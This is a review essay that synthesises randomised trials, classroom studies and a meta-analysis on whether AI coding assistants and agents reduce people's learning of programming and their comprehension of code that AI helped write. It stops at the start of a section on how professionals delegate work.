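The results for Trio and for the 176 Python students are too far apart for chance to be a likely explanation. Model quality doesn't explain the difference well either, since Shen and Tamkin's developers learned less with GPT-4o and Contractor and Reyes's students learned more with the same model. A stronger model wouldn't have helped the developers finish the Trio tasks correctly, since GPT-4o could already do that, though it might have explained the code better.

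People who finish early with an assistant may learn less because they spend less time on the subject. This could account for some of the loss among the C students, who finished eight minutes sooner. But the developers learning Trio saved only two minutes, so their loss must come mostly from how they spent their time. Lehmann and colleagues kept everyone at their desks for the full 45 minutes. Contractor and Reyes's two groups spent the same time on average, but the students with AI spent a smaller share of it writing and a larger share reading and looking things up.

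People may also try harder to learn when they have a reason to. Lehmann and colleagues paid students for correct answers on the final test, and Contractor and Reyes tied payment to performance too. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told people to hurry. The children in the Codex trial also received a fixed reward, but they had to work on the generated code before they could continue the course.

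The results may also differ because the tests measured different things. Lehmann and colleagues had people write programs, while Shen and Tamkin only asked questions about code and concepts. A person might lose some ability to explain or debug code and still write simple programs as well as before. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the children took both kinds of test and the Codex group did at least as well on each.

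Prior knowledge also seems to matter, but not in a simple way. Lehmann and colleagues found that the chatbot helped students with more prior knowledge and harmed those with less, and the children with good Scratch scores gained most from Codex. Yet Shen and Tamkin's developers learned less with AI, although most had years of experience. They may have known enough to get a Trio program working without needing to understand it.

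The most convincing explanation is that people learn with an assistant when something makes them do more with its answer than accept it, such as a follow-up exercise, a fixed amount of time, or money that depends on a later test. The Trio trial had only a quiz with no reward. This explanation is an inference from trials that differ in many ways, and none of them varied pay, time pressure and follow-up exercises separately. Contractor and Reyes's results also fit this explanation. The gains lasted for students who used the AI like a tutor and faded for those who had it write their essays, although here too the students chose how to use it.

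### Longer periods and coding agents

None of these trials tested people more than about a week after they stopped using AI, and learning to program takes months or years. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed professional engineers for longer, and some reported that AI had made new libraries and languages much easier to pick up. Their reports don't contradict the Trio result, because someone can quickly become productive with a library and still do badly on questions about how it works, and they may not notice what they don't know if they have never had to explain it.

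The other gap is that Shen and Tamkin tested a chatbot rather than a coding agent. Their chatbot users all had to decide what to ask and then get the answer into their program, while an agent could have done both from a single request. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to cause larger losses, since agents leave people with even less to do, and they call their result a lower bound.

That prediction is reasonable, but it may be wrong about the source of the extra loss. GPT-4o could already complete both Trio tasks, so an agent would change little for the four people who had the chatbot write everything. An agent would matter more for the other 20, because far more of them might delegate if that were easiest. Only 16 of the 25 chatbot users with recordings had it generate any code, and 21 asked it to explain something.

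Trials with coding agents have begun to appear, but they don't yet settle how agents affect learning. *(Im)Paired Programming (2026)* had people build websites with agents, but it tested how well participants understood the site they had just made, not learning.

*AI Cosmos* (2026) describes an AI agent system that sets up a practical scenario in which learners write, run and debug the code themselves. In a trial registered in advance, 54 people studied algorithms (step-by-step methods for solving problems) with this system, a chatbot acting as a teacher, or an ordinary chatbot. A week later they tried two new problems. Those who had used the system improved most, among both low and high scorers at the start. This test measured learning better than most because it came after a delay and required people to adapt what they had practised. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show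 how any version compares with studying from a textbook and coding unaided. The groups were also small, with fewer than 20 people each.

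## Trials of whether people understand the code an AI wrote for them

People who don't plan to become better programmers may still need to fix their own program next month or explain it to a colleague. In four trials from 2026, researchers had people build something with an AI assistant and then tested how well they understood the code they had just handed in, which can suffer even if general skill doesn't. In all four, people did worse on code that AI had helped to write. The difference was largest when they had to recognise or recall the code from memory, and smaller when they could look at it.

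### A game built with an agent

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Nishant Balepur and colleagues had 54 computer science students build a browser game called zic-zac-zoe. Two players take turns placing two symbols on a five-by-five board, and a player wins by filling a row or column but not a diagonal. The students had 50 minutes and a written list of requirements. Nobody told them they would be asked about their code afterward.

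Half of them worked with an agent that edited their files, showed its changes for approval and summarised what it had done. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code, wouldn't do the project for them, and gave only a few generic lines at a time. Both assistants ran on GPT-4.1. The chatbot group replaced a group with no AI, because participants in such groups often use AI secretly, as a quarter of the people in one of Shen and Tamkin's pilots did. This chatbot was far more restrictive than those in the learning trials, which would write a whole solution on request. The trial therefore compares delegating code with writing it yourself using something like a reference book.

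The agent group finished sooner and built more accurate games. All the students then answered 12 multiple-choice questions about their own files, and the only code they could see was the snippets in the questions. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions from each student's code, and the researchers checked samples. In the table, a positive effect size means the chatbot group did better.

| What the question required | Agent group | Chatbot group | Effect size |
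|---|---|---|---|
| Pick out the names used in the code | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Say which of two equivalent snippets was in the code | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| Say what a snippet is for | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| Predict what would happen if a snippet changed | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

Across the four kinds of question, the agent group averaged about 67% and the chatbot group about 84%. The first three gaps are statistically significant and the last is not.

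The largest gap is the least worrying. Guessing would give 50% on those questions, so the agent group could hardly recognise its own code. But the two snippets did the same thing, so a wrong answer shows only that a student hadn't read the text closely or had forgotten it. Not knowing what a snippet is for is more serious, because anyone who wants to change a program has to find the right place first. The last row is closest to what a person needs to know before editing the code, and the groups scored level on it. Balepur and colleagues suggest that those questions were too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved but not how the code produced it. The second explanation seems more likely, since the chatbot group got a quarter of the questions wrong.

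### Changing the game afterwards

The students then had 20 minutes to extend their games by making the four corners a winning position, colouring the symbols and adding a reset button. Everyone now had the restricted chatbot, so the former agent users were working by hand on code they mostly hadn't written. They still scored about 4 percentage points higher than the others, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.71; 95% confidence interval from 16 points lower to 24 points higher).

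That result combines two larger effects that nearly cancel out. Balepur and colleagues estimated them with a path model, which splits the difference between two groups into parts attributed to other measurements. The agent users started the extension with better games, which added about 18 points, but they understood their code less well, which took away about 20. The remaining 6 points or so in their favour were not significant. Without the better starting point, the agent group would have been roughly 14 points behind. Balepur and colleagues report this reversal, in which a student who had used the chatbot would probably extend their game better than an agent user whose first game worked equally well.

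That adjusted comparison is hard to interpret. The first games worked so well because of the agent, so subtracting their head start removes one of the agent's benefits. The comparison also involves different kinds of people, since a student who built an equally good game with the restricted chatbot was probably a stronger programmer than the average agent user. The 12-question quiz everyone took beforehand can correct for only part of that difference. For a similar reason, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues chose not to adjust their results for time spent on the task, which the assistant had changed.

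For someone deciding whether to use an agent, the unadjusted result is more useful. After one session, the agent users were about as good at changing their games by hand as the students who had written most of their own code. The agent users might fall behind later, because a better first version helps only once, while not understanding the code well makes every later change by hand harder, but the trial stopped after one change.

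### Recalling code, explaining it and finding mistakes in it

In the trial by Bergh and colleagues, first-year students wrote C functions with either ChatGPT or web search. The students with ChatGPT again wrote better programs but scored lower on questions about them, both straight afterwards and two days later. Both groups forgot at about the same rate, so the students with ChatGPT must have learned less while they were working.

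Asked straight afterwards to recall a line of their own code, 24% of the students with ChatGPT couldn't recall even part of one, compared with 4% of the students without AI. Two days later, the share had risen to 41% for the students with ChatGPT and was still 4% for the others. These figures come from a single question, and the researchers didn't test whether the change over time was more than chance.

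Someone who can't recall any of a program's code might still find and fix a fault in it quickly, because programmers normally have the file open. Bergh and colleagues didn't ask anyone to change or repair a program, so their trial can't show whether the students with ChatGPT would have been worse at this.

Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Understanding?*, let people look at their code while they answered questions about it. The 69 participants were 47 students, 8 researchers and 14 professional developers in Italy, Spain and Switzerland. Each did one programming task with any AI tools they liked and another with none, with up to 75 minutes for each. One task was to write a new program, such as an app for keeping a list of gift ideas, and the other was usually to extend an existing one, such as the game Snake.

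The median task-completion score was 84 out of 100 with AI and 35 without it. OpenAI's o1 model then generated up to nine questions about each person's code. Some were about where the program did a certain thing, and others were about why the person had chosen an approach. Participants had 20 minutes to answer. They could look at the code but couldn't use AI or web search. The median share of correct answers was 87.5% for code written with AI and 100% for code written without it.

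This result agrees with the other trials, but the loss of understanding is modest. People had about eight questions each, so the medians differ by one wrong answer. People using AI also had more than twice as much of a working program to explain, so some of the loss may come from having to search through more code. That is still a burden for whoever maintains it.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports a trial that is closer to real maintenance. In it, 35 students, academics and professional developers each wrote one short Java method by hand and another with a chatbot running Qwen3-32B. For a third method, they read only the description. A researcher then planted mistakes in all three, such as a reversed condition or a number that was off by one. The participants, who hadn't known this was coming, had to find the mistakes without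 help.

Participants found 88.5% of the mistakes in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with the chatbot, and 66.9% in code they had never seen. The searches took about 2 minutes, 2½ minutes and 4 minutes respectively. On both measures, their results with the chatbot code were closer to those with their own code than to those with unfamiliar code. Prompting, testing and correcting the chatbot's answers evidently taught them something about the code.

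In this trial, the chatbot saved about ten minutes of programming per method and added half a minute to the later search for mistakes. The harm from missed mistakes is harder to estimate because it depends on the stakes of the program. The test may also exaggerate the benefit of writing code by hand. Each program was correct until the researcher altered it, so anyone who remembered the original could spot the change. Participants said they had spotted from memory 59% of the mistakes they found in their own code and 34% of those they found in the chatbot-assisted code. Memory wouldn't help with a mistake that had been in the code from the start, though it would help someone notice that a colleague or an agent had broken something later.

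| Trial | Assistant | Test | With the assistant | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balepur and colleagues | Agent with GPT-4.1 | Multiple-choice questions, code hidden | 67% | 84% (chatbot limited to snippets) |
| Bergh and colleagues | ChatGPT-4.5 | Written questions, code hidden | 41% | 53% (web search) |
| Martin-Lopez and colleagues | Any AI tools | Written questions, code open | 87.5% (median) | 100% (median, no AI) |
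| Oertel and colleagues | Chatbot with Qwen3-32B | Finding planted mistakes | 80% | 88.5% (no AI) |

Other researchers have found no clear loss of understanding. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had people add features to an existing program with and without GitHub Copilot. Participants completed more of the work with Copilot, and understood the program about equally well. One person passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first solution, then scored 5 out of 13 on comprehension. Oertel and colleagues also cite a trial by Alakmeh and colleagues in which 21 people understood code about as well with AI as without it.

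Both trials were small (the Copilot one had 15 participants, according to Oertel and colleagues), so they could easily have missed a moderate loss of understanding. The Copilot result may also have come about because someone else had written most of the program in both conditions, so writing the new part by hand wouldn't have taught participants much about the rest.

### How people prompted and accepted edits

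Balepur and colleagues looked among their 27 agent users for habits that might limit any loss of comprehension from using AI. They call this analysis exploratory because the students chose their own habits and many used several.

Twenty-five of the 27 students pasted requirements from the task description into the agent, and nearly 80% of all prompts were pasted requirements. These 25 students averaged 65% on the comprehension questions. Nine students rephrased at least one requirement in technical terms, for instance by naming the part of the page where a message should appear, and they averaged 74%. The six who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64%, although asking for explanations was associated with high quiz scores in Shen and Tamkin's trial. Groups of nine and six are too small for either pattern to be reliable.

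Scores varied by a similar amount depending on how students approved the agent's edits. The seven who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78%. The twenty who clicked a button to accept everything at once averaged 66%. The six who typed their next request, which accepted the previous edits automatically, averaged 62%.

Careful approval may have helped, but the students who did it also knew more already. On the background quiz, those who approved each file averaged 71%, and those who let edits through automatically averaged 60%. The ranking stayed the same when Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quiz scores. Even the most careful group scored below the chatbot group's 84%, and the researchers suggest that reviewing code may never build as much understanding as writing it. That goes further than the evidence, because approval only required clicking "Accept" for each of three files,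 and nobody in the trial had to read and test the code until they could explain it.

Oertel and colleagues found a related pattern in an analysis they hadn't planned. They measured how much of each person's final code came straight from the chatbot, and how much of the task description the person had copied into prompts. People who did more of either were slower to find the planted mistakes, and people who did a lot of both were slower still. Two teams, using different tests, have now linked copying the task into a prompt with weaker comprehension. But neither team assigned anyone to copy, and a person who is tired, bored or out of their depth may both paste more and understand less.

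In the C trial, 15 of the 29 students with ChatGPT pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the answer. The other 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. Bergh and colleagues noticed this split during the sessions and recommend an experiment that tells students which way to work. Until somebody runs one, we can't rule out that the recall gap comes mostly from the 15 who pasted. One student tried to use ChatGPT as a tutor that gave hints instead of solutions, but the conversation went in circles and the student never reached the third task.

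The length of the code may matter too. Among the agent users in Balepur and colleagues' study, those whose game logic had fewer lines and fewer comments understood it better, though this is also only a correlation. The agent group's files averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for the chatbot group, partly because the agent group had met more of the requirements. Asking an agent for the shortest clear version takes little effort.

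### Feeling that the code is one's own

Bergh and colleagues also asked students how much of the submitted code they considered theirs. Students with ChatGPT said 45% on average, and students with web search said 81%. The two groups also rated statements such as "This is MY code" on a five-point scale, averaging 2.9 and 4.3 respectively. Asked how they would credit the work if they published it, 13 of the 26 students without AI named themselves as the sole developer, compared with 2 of the 29 with ChatGPT. Eleven of the 29 would have listed ChatGPT as an equal or the main developer.

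These answers may simply be accurate, given how many students had pasted in the whole task. A weak feeling of ownership is also a different thing from weak comprehension, since a person can understand a library thoroughly without feeling that it is theirs. Bergh and colleagues think both results reflect students being less involved in the work. (Martin-Lopez and colleagues use "code ownership" for something else, the ability to answer questions about code one has produced.)

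People seem to have a fair idea of what they have missed. Students in the zic-zac-zoe trial who rated their understanding higher scored higher on the questions. Oertel and colleagues found that self-ratings predicted how quickly people found mistakes, although about half of their participants gave the same rating to the code they had written alone and the code they had written with the chatbot. Knowing that they understood less didn't put people off using an agent. Students in Balepur and colleagues' chatbot group rated the agent 3.9 out of 5 for future work and their own chatbot 2.7. One student agreed that the chatbot was better for learning, but asked what the point of learning was when AI could build the program.

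### Whether knowing how to program still helps

That student's question is also a practical one, because knowing how to program might help someone direct an agent better even if the agent writes all the code. The two relevant studies seem at first to disagree.

Balepur and colleagues compared each student's score on the background quiz, which covered the three languages used to build web pages, with their later results. In the chatbot group, students with higher scores built better games. In the agent group, the score made no clear difference because nearly everyone's game was good, so a teacher or employer could not have told the novices from the experts by their games. In both groups, students with higher scores understood their code better.

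In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) found that knowledge did affect the finished program. They recruited 100 university students in Zurich who had taken at least one computing course, and preregistered their main analyses. The students made small web apps by typing requests to an agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers hid all the code and blurred the display that showed the agent was working. Each student also took a 12-question computer science test and a test of general reasoning, and wrote a short essay explaining a technical idea to a non-expert.

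Students who did better on the computer science test tended to make better apps (r = 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), as did better essay writers (r = 0.29). Together the two scores explained about 21% of the variation in app quality. The share explained only by the computer science score was about twice the share explained only by the writing score.

General ability could explain some of these correlations. After Thorgeirsson and colleagues adjusted for the reasoning test, the correlation for computer science fell to 0.28 but remained significant, while the one for writing fell to 0.19 and was no longer significant. The adjustment is incomplete because the reasoning test had only 16 questions and measured ability roughly. The study is also correlational, so it doesn't establish that taking a computing course would make someone better at vibe coding.

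Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that the stronger students did better because computing courses teach people to break a problem into parts and describe precisely what a program should do, or give them useful vocabulary. Reading the code wasn't what helped them, and practice with AI doesn't seem to explain their advantage either. Students who reported more frequent use of language models made slightly worse apps (r = −0.26), perhaps because weaker writers rely on such models more. A grader who saw neither the apps nor the essay scores rated the quality of each student's prompts, and these ratings predicted app quality better than either test did (r = 0.48).

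The two studies most likely differ because of what students had to tell the agent. Balepur and colleagues gave them a list of requirements, which nearly everyone pasted in. Thorgeirsson and colleagues deliberately gave them no such text, so students had to explore a working example, such as a meal planner, and describe what it did or what they needed to add. They earned only 45% of the available points on average, which left plenty of room for differences in skill to affect the scores. In a real project nobody hands the person a finished list of requirements, so the second study is probably the better guide to whether programming knowledge helps. It may still miss part of the difficulty, since a person with a new idea has no working example to explore.

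### What stronger models might change

The assistants in these studies are much less capable than those of late 2026. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 date from spring 2025, and Oertel and colleagues chose Qwen3-32B because they could run it on their own equipment and keep participants' data private. A current agent should be able to build zic-zac-zoe from its list of requirements in one attempt.

Stronger models could weaken comprehension further by giving people fewer reasons to look at the code. When Oertel and colleagues tested Qwen3 on one of their three tasks, a grade calculator, its first attempt was wrong all ten times. Participants who did that task with the chatbot therefore had to find the problem and ask again, or fix the code themselves. Five participants said that the errors they had made while programming later helped them find the planted ones. People miss that experience when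 a model succeeds at once. But Oertel and colleagues also point out that a better model might write code closer to what the person expects, which would be easier to follow. Nobody has yet tested which effect is larger.

Better agents also reduce the need to change a program by hand. Balepur and colleagues took the agent away for the extension to see what students could do without it, which matters during an outage or on confidential work. When the agent is available, the owner of a zic-zac-zoe game would ask it for a reset button and then have to judge whether it had added the button properly. None of the four comprehension trials tested that judgment directly. The search for planted mistakes comes closest. In that trial, people who had used a chatbot missed 20% of the mistakes, compared with 11.5% in code they had written alone. But a test or a second model can often catch a mistake like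 a reversed condition. A person needs to catch changes that work but defeat the program's purpose, and the planted mistakes didn't include any of those.

The link between programming knowledge and success at vibe coding may weaken too. Some students in Thorgeirsson and colleagues' study ran out of time just before reaching a correct solution, which would happen less often with a faster and more reliable model. A better model also fills in more of what a vague request leaves out, so novices should get ordinary apps right more often. But it can't infer that a meal planner must stay within a particular budget if the person never mentions one.

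Few of the questions in these trials were about the reasons for choices in the code, which Naur considered central to understanding a program. Martin-Lopez and colleagues did ask some, such as why a participant had compared dates in a particular way. If an agent made that choice, the participant may have no reason of their own to give, and a better agent will make more such choices without asking.

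## Programming classes and pooled results

Most of the trials so far lasted an hour or two, and the longest ran for three weeks. Students on a programming course do homework for months, can use any assistant at home, and often sit a supervised exam. Researchers have studied such courses directly, and have also pooled small studies to get a steadier estimate than any single one gives. On average, students who learned with AI have done about as well on unaided exams as those who learned without it, but the results include some clear losses and some clear gains.

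### Pooling ten studies of learning

A meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies into one estimate. For *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) registered their plan in December 2025 and searched four databases for papers published since 2019. They found 10,115 records, removed duplicates, screened the remaining 8,425 by title and abstract, and kept 221. They obtained the full text of 204 of these and included 17, rejecting most of the others because of their design. Following citations to and from those 17 papers added six more. Of the final 23 studies, 14 measured productivity and ten measured learning, with the trial in which children learned Python with Codex counted in both groups.

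The studies used different exam scales. To compare their results, Maier and colleagues divided the difference in average score between students with and without AI by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. A small correction for studies with few participants then gives Hedges' g.

Suppose 200 students take a course, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant average 63 marks on the exam and the others 60, with a standard deviation of 15, so the effect is 3 divided by 15, or 0.2. In another course, with 50 students and a different exam, those with the assistant average 27 marks and the others 30, with a standard deviation of 6, so the effect is −0.5.

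How to combine these two invented results depends on why they disagree. If AI has the same true effect on both courses and the results differ only by chance, the larger course gets about 80% of the weight because its result is more precise, and the pooled effect is a small gain of about +0.06. Maier and colleagues assumed instead that the true effect varies between settings. Even a very large course is then evidence about only one setting, so the weights become more equal. With as much variation as they found among the real studies, the larger course gets about 55% of the weight and the pooled effect is a small loss of −0.11. Neither pooled effect describes what happened on either course.

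The ten real studies had 1,069 participants and supplied 11 comparisons, with a pooled effect of 0.14. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.47, so the data are compatible with a small loss, no effect or a moderate gain. The table converts this result, and Maier and colleagues' two splits of it, into marks on an exam with a standard deviation of 15.

| Studies | Comparisons | Pooled effect (95% interval) | Difference in marks |
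|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11 | 0.14 (−0.18 to 0.47) | +2 (−3 to +7) |
| AI group could use AI in the exam | 3 | 0.76 (0.24 to 1.28) | +11 (+4 to +19) |
| Nobody could use AI in the exam | 8 | −0.06 (−0.36 to 0.24) | −1 (−5 to +4) |
| Lower risk of bias | 5 | −0.04 (−0.52 to 0.43) | −1 (−8 to +7) |
| Higher risk of bias | 6 | 0.32 (−0.14 to 0.78) | +5 (−2 to +12) |

The overall figure of 0.14 combines exams that allowed AI, which measure task performance, with exams that didn't, which measure learning. The best pooled estimate for learning is therefore −0.06, a loss of about one mark, and the true effect could easily be zero.

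Risk of bias is a rating of how easily flaws in a study's design could have distorted its result. The studies with a higher risk found larger benefits, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.28). It may also reflect whether the exam allowed AI, because all three studies that did are in the higher-risk group. The exact size of the 0.76 benefit is therefore doubtful, though students would be expected to score higher when an assistant can help them answer.

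Whether students could use AI in the exam accounted for about 45% of the variation between studies. The programming language, the length of the course, the students' level of education and the type of assistant explained none of it. With only 11 comparisons, though, Maier and colleagues could have missed a real effect of any of these.

### What people gained in speed

Maier and colleagues also measured productivity, by how quickly people finished a task or how much code they produced. The pooled effect was 0.33 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.58), a clear but moderate gain. The effect depended heavily on the setting. It was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two figures are not distinguishable from zero.

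Laboratory tasks are short and self-contained. In a large existing project, people also have to understand old code, coordinate with others and check that nothing else has broken, and an assistant that writes code quickly may save little of that time. Most hobby projects are closer to the laboratory tasks, since one person builds something small and new. But Maier and colleagues rated all seven laboratory comparisons at high risk of bias, so part of the 0.73 may come from weak study design.

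These figures are also becoming dated. Six of the 16 productivity comparisons tested GitHub Copilot when it ran on GPT-3, and the newest tested tools from 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to how much time a coding agent saves in late 2026. They do show that a tool can speed people up a lot while barely improving their learning, as happened with the children who used Codex.

### Homework scores and exam scores

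Homework has become a poor measure of what students know. *Changes in Coding Behavior and Performance Since the Introduction of LLMs* (Zhang, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) follows one assignment in a cloud computing course at Carnegie Mellon University that stayed essentially the same from autumn 2020 to spring 2025. The course banned AI on it. Students could complete the task in as few as 40 new lines of code and submit as often as they liked. In nine of the ten semesters, nearly everyone who tried it got full marks.

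The way students reached full marks changed after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. By spring 2025, they were changing almost ten times as many lines in total before their final version, their finished programs were longer, and each new submission raised their score by less. This is consistent with students pasting in generated code, because models often rewrite parts of a program that nobody asked them to change. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that students learned less. They may be right, but they had no results from an unaided exam to test this.

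*Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (2026) found that assignment scores and final grades barely changed as students took up AI. It attributes this partly to students being able to resubmit work until it passed every test, and partly to earlier students already having help from teaching assistants, classmates and websites. Under those conditions, grades could stay flat even if students were learning more or less than before.

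Supervised exams are more informative. Racovan, May and colleagues (2026), in *Argus*, studied six spring semesters of a C programming course at Purdue University between 2020 and 2026, all with the same instructor. Students wrote programs for homework, then wrote similar ones in closed-book exams. The university's server saved intermediate versions of each student's homework, and the researchers' software, Argus, searched them for signs of AI use, such as features of C that the course hadn't taught, or 30 or more new lines added at a rate of at least 15 a minute. In spring 2026, three staff members checked the most suspicious cases by hand and flagged 267 of 584 students, about 46%.

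Flagged students averaged 61.9% across the three exams, and the others averaged 73.5%. The more homework staff had flagged, the lower the exam score tended to be:

| Flagged assignments | Average exam score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.5% |
| 1 | 69.4% |
| 2 | 65.0% |
| 5 | 59.0% |
| 8 or more | 54.4% |

Racovan and colleagues conclude that students who rely heavily on AI don't develop the ability to program alone. The table fits that conclusion, but it would also fit if students who were already struggling copied more. They cite earlier research that linked plagiarism to lower grades, some of it from before ChatGPT existed, so part of the gap probably comes from which students copy. The software is also much better at detecting pasted code than at detecting that a student asked AI to explain a loop. The unflagged group presumably includes some students who used AI that way, so the gap doesn't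 measure the effect of AI in general.

Comparing whole classes avoids the problem of which students choose to copy, because every class contains some struggling students. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) made that comparison for an introductory course that began to allow AI, added interviews about students' code and reorganised its teaching. On the first exam, students scored about 2 percentage points higher than the autumn 2023 and autumn 2024 classes. On the second, they scored about the same as the 2023 class and about 2 points higher than the 2024 class. None of these differences was statistically significant. The earlier classes could already use ChatGPT at home, so the study compares two policies on AI rather than access with no access.

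### Copying during ChatGPT outages

Lehmann and colleagues found a way to separate the effect of copying from differences between students who copy and those who don't. Besides their laboratory trials, they studied 113 graduate students on two Python courses at a Dutch university in spring 2023. The courses lasted four or five weeks, with graded homework after each lecture. Nobody recorded who used ChatGPT, so the researchers put every homework question to the same model 50 times and measured how closely each student's answer matched the most similar of the 50 responses.

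The researchers then adjusted for each student's general level and each question's difficulty. Submitting an answer identical to ChatGPT's was associated with a grade 18 points higher out of 100 on that question, but 2 points lower on each later question. These estimates could still be misleading, because a student may copy during a bad week, when they would have done worse anyway.

ChatGPT's outages helped with that problem because they made copying harder for whoever was working at the time, whatever their ability. When Lehmann and colleagues used only the differences in copying that outages caused, each copied answer lowered later grades by 6 points and no longer clearly helped on the question itself.

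The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Taken literally, it implies that ten copied answers would lower a student's grade on the next question by 60 points, in courses where the average grade was 95. Students could use ChatGPT again on the later homework, so the study still lacks an unaided exam. But it is better evidence than the Purdue gap that using a model in place of practice can cause harm.

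The laboratory trials help explain why the harm appeared on the courses but not in the laboratory. Chatbot users in the trial that allowed pasting asked for about three more solutions each and finished 1.7 more exercises than chatbot users in the trial that blocked pasting. They also got 1.4 fewer questions right on the final test than students who couldn't paste but had finished the same number of exercises. In the laboratory, these two effects roughly cancelled out. On a real course, nearly everyone has time to finish the homework, so working faster doesn't let students cover more, and only the loss of understanding remains.

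Students didn't seem to notice this trade-off. In the trial that allowed pasting, 42% of requests for a solution came from students who hadn't yet attempted the question. Across both trials, students who used the chatbot rated their own learning about a third of a point higher on a five-point scale than students without it who had improved by the same amount.

### Offering GPT-4 to a free online course

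*The GPT Surprise* (Nie, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger trial, run in 2023 in Stanford University's free online course Code in Place. It included the 5,831 students, from 146 countries, who were still active after the first week. The researchers gave a randomly chosen 60% of them access to a GPT-4 chat window, set up to avoid giving out homework solutions, and told them about it by email. Nine days later, all the students could take an optional exam.

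Only 14% of students with access used the chat window before the exam. The offer of access seems to have discouraged participation in the course. Students who received it completed less homework, and 44.1% of them took the exam, compared with 48.4% of the others. The drop was largest among people with moderate programming experience. Nie and colleagues suggest that the offer may have made programming jobs look less secure, or that some students distrusted AI or left to learn from ChatGPT directly. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

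Among students who took the exam, those with access to GPT-4 averaged 87.0 and the others 86.1. About a fifth of the exam-takers with access had used it. If access affected only their scores, they must have gained about 4.5 points on average to raise the group's average by 0.9. An estimate that also uses predicted scores for students who skipped the exam is 6.9 points, with a 90% interval from 0.3 to 14.1. Neither estimate is statistically significant after Nie and colleagues adjust for the number of comparisons they made.

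The calculation is also fragile because the offer changed who took the exam. If a few weaker students skipped it, the average would rise without anyone having learned more. The evidence that some people lost interest is stronger than the evidence that users learned more, and exam scores don't measure that loss of interest because people who leave have no scores.

Maier and colleagues did not include this trial or Lehmann and colleagues' work in the ten studies of learning they pooled. This may be because they searched for those studies using the terms "developer" or "programmer", and neither paper's abstract contains either word.

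### Teachers designing the assistant

The best result for AI over a full term comes from *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026). The trial covered about 7,200 students in 55 classes between spring 2025 and spring 2026. The classes taught applied subjects such as statistics, machine learning and simulation, rather than programming itself. Each teacher designed AI tools for their own class, and the researchers randomly chose which classes got them immediately and which got them a term later.

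On exams without AI, students in classes that had the tools scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than expected from earlier years and from classes still waiting for the tools (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59). That is about 5 marks on an exam with a standard deviation of 15. Unlike the students in Code in Place, they didn't become measurably less engaged. Most teachers required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer, but the trial was too small to show which designs worked.

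The 0.32 shows what a teacher's own design adds to whatever students were already doing. It doesn't show that AI is better than no AI, because students in the waiting classes could presumably use ordinary chatbots at home.

### Why the average and the trials can both be right

A pooled effect near zero can be consistent with the loss of 0.74 standard deviations in Shen and Tamkin's Trio trial. Maier and colleagues' interval for exams without AI, −0.36 to 0.24, excludes that loss, but it is an interval for the average across all settings, and individual settings vary far more. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that the true effects in similar studies would mostly fall between −0.8 and 0.7, a range that includes both the Trio result and Li and colleagues' gain.

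Maier and colleagues' search also ended in December 2025, a month before the Trio trial came out. Bergh and Vassar later found a loss of similar size in a trial where first-year students wrote C functions. By the same rough method, adding these two trials and Lehmann and colleagues' two laboratory trials to the pool would lower the average for unaided tests only from −0.06 to about −0.1.

The pooled studies also covered different learners. They were schoolchildren and university students, while most of the Trio developers had been programming for years. Students also differ in how they use an assistant. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) taught Python to 81 students in sessions of about an hour and three quarters, and randomly gave 54 of them GPT-4o. On the practice assignment, 28 of the 54 mainly took the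 model's answers with little thought, 16 mainly tried each problem first, five mainly checked the answers, and five hardly used it. Those who tried first or checked did better on the exam, which they took without AI, and tended to know more beforehand. The difference in habits accounted for nearly a third of the link between prior knowledge and exam scores.

That trial paid students partly according to their exam results, and about half of those with the model still copied. Rewarding learning is therefore not always enough to make people work on an answer, though the students were also paid for the assignment, where copying helped.

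How much people were allowed to delegate also varied. For example, the chat window in Code in Place withheld solutions, while the Trio chatbot would write them on request. Pooling studies of such different arrangements will produce an average that describes few of them accurately.

Another problem with real courses is that students in the group without AI may use it anyway. In Code in Place's 2023 survey, only about 2% of students said they had used ChatGPT outside the course. At Purdue three years later, staff flagged nearly half the class for suspected AI use. Such use can hide a real loss or gain, so a null result from a recent course is weaker evidence than one from a laboratory where researchers watch the screens.

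None of the ten pooled studies of learning tested a coding agent, so their average may overstate how much students learn when they hand an agent the whole assignment.

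## What developers and hobbyists delegate, and why

At work and at home, people decide for themselves how much AI help to use, whereas in a trial or a class someone else decides. Surveys, interviews and usage records provide a good but rough picture of what people choose and their stated reasons. They are much weaker evidence of how those choices affect people, who can be badly wrong about something as simple as how fast they work.

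### What professionals hand over

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 records of work in Claude Code from that month and the previous February. Its strongest models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

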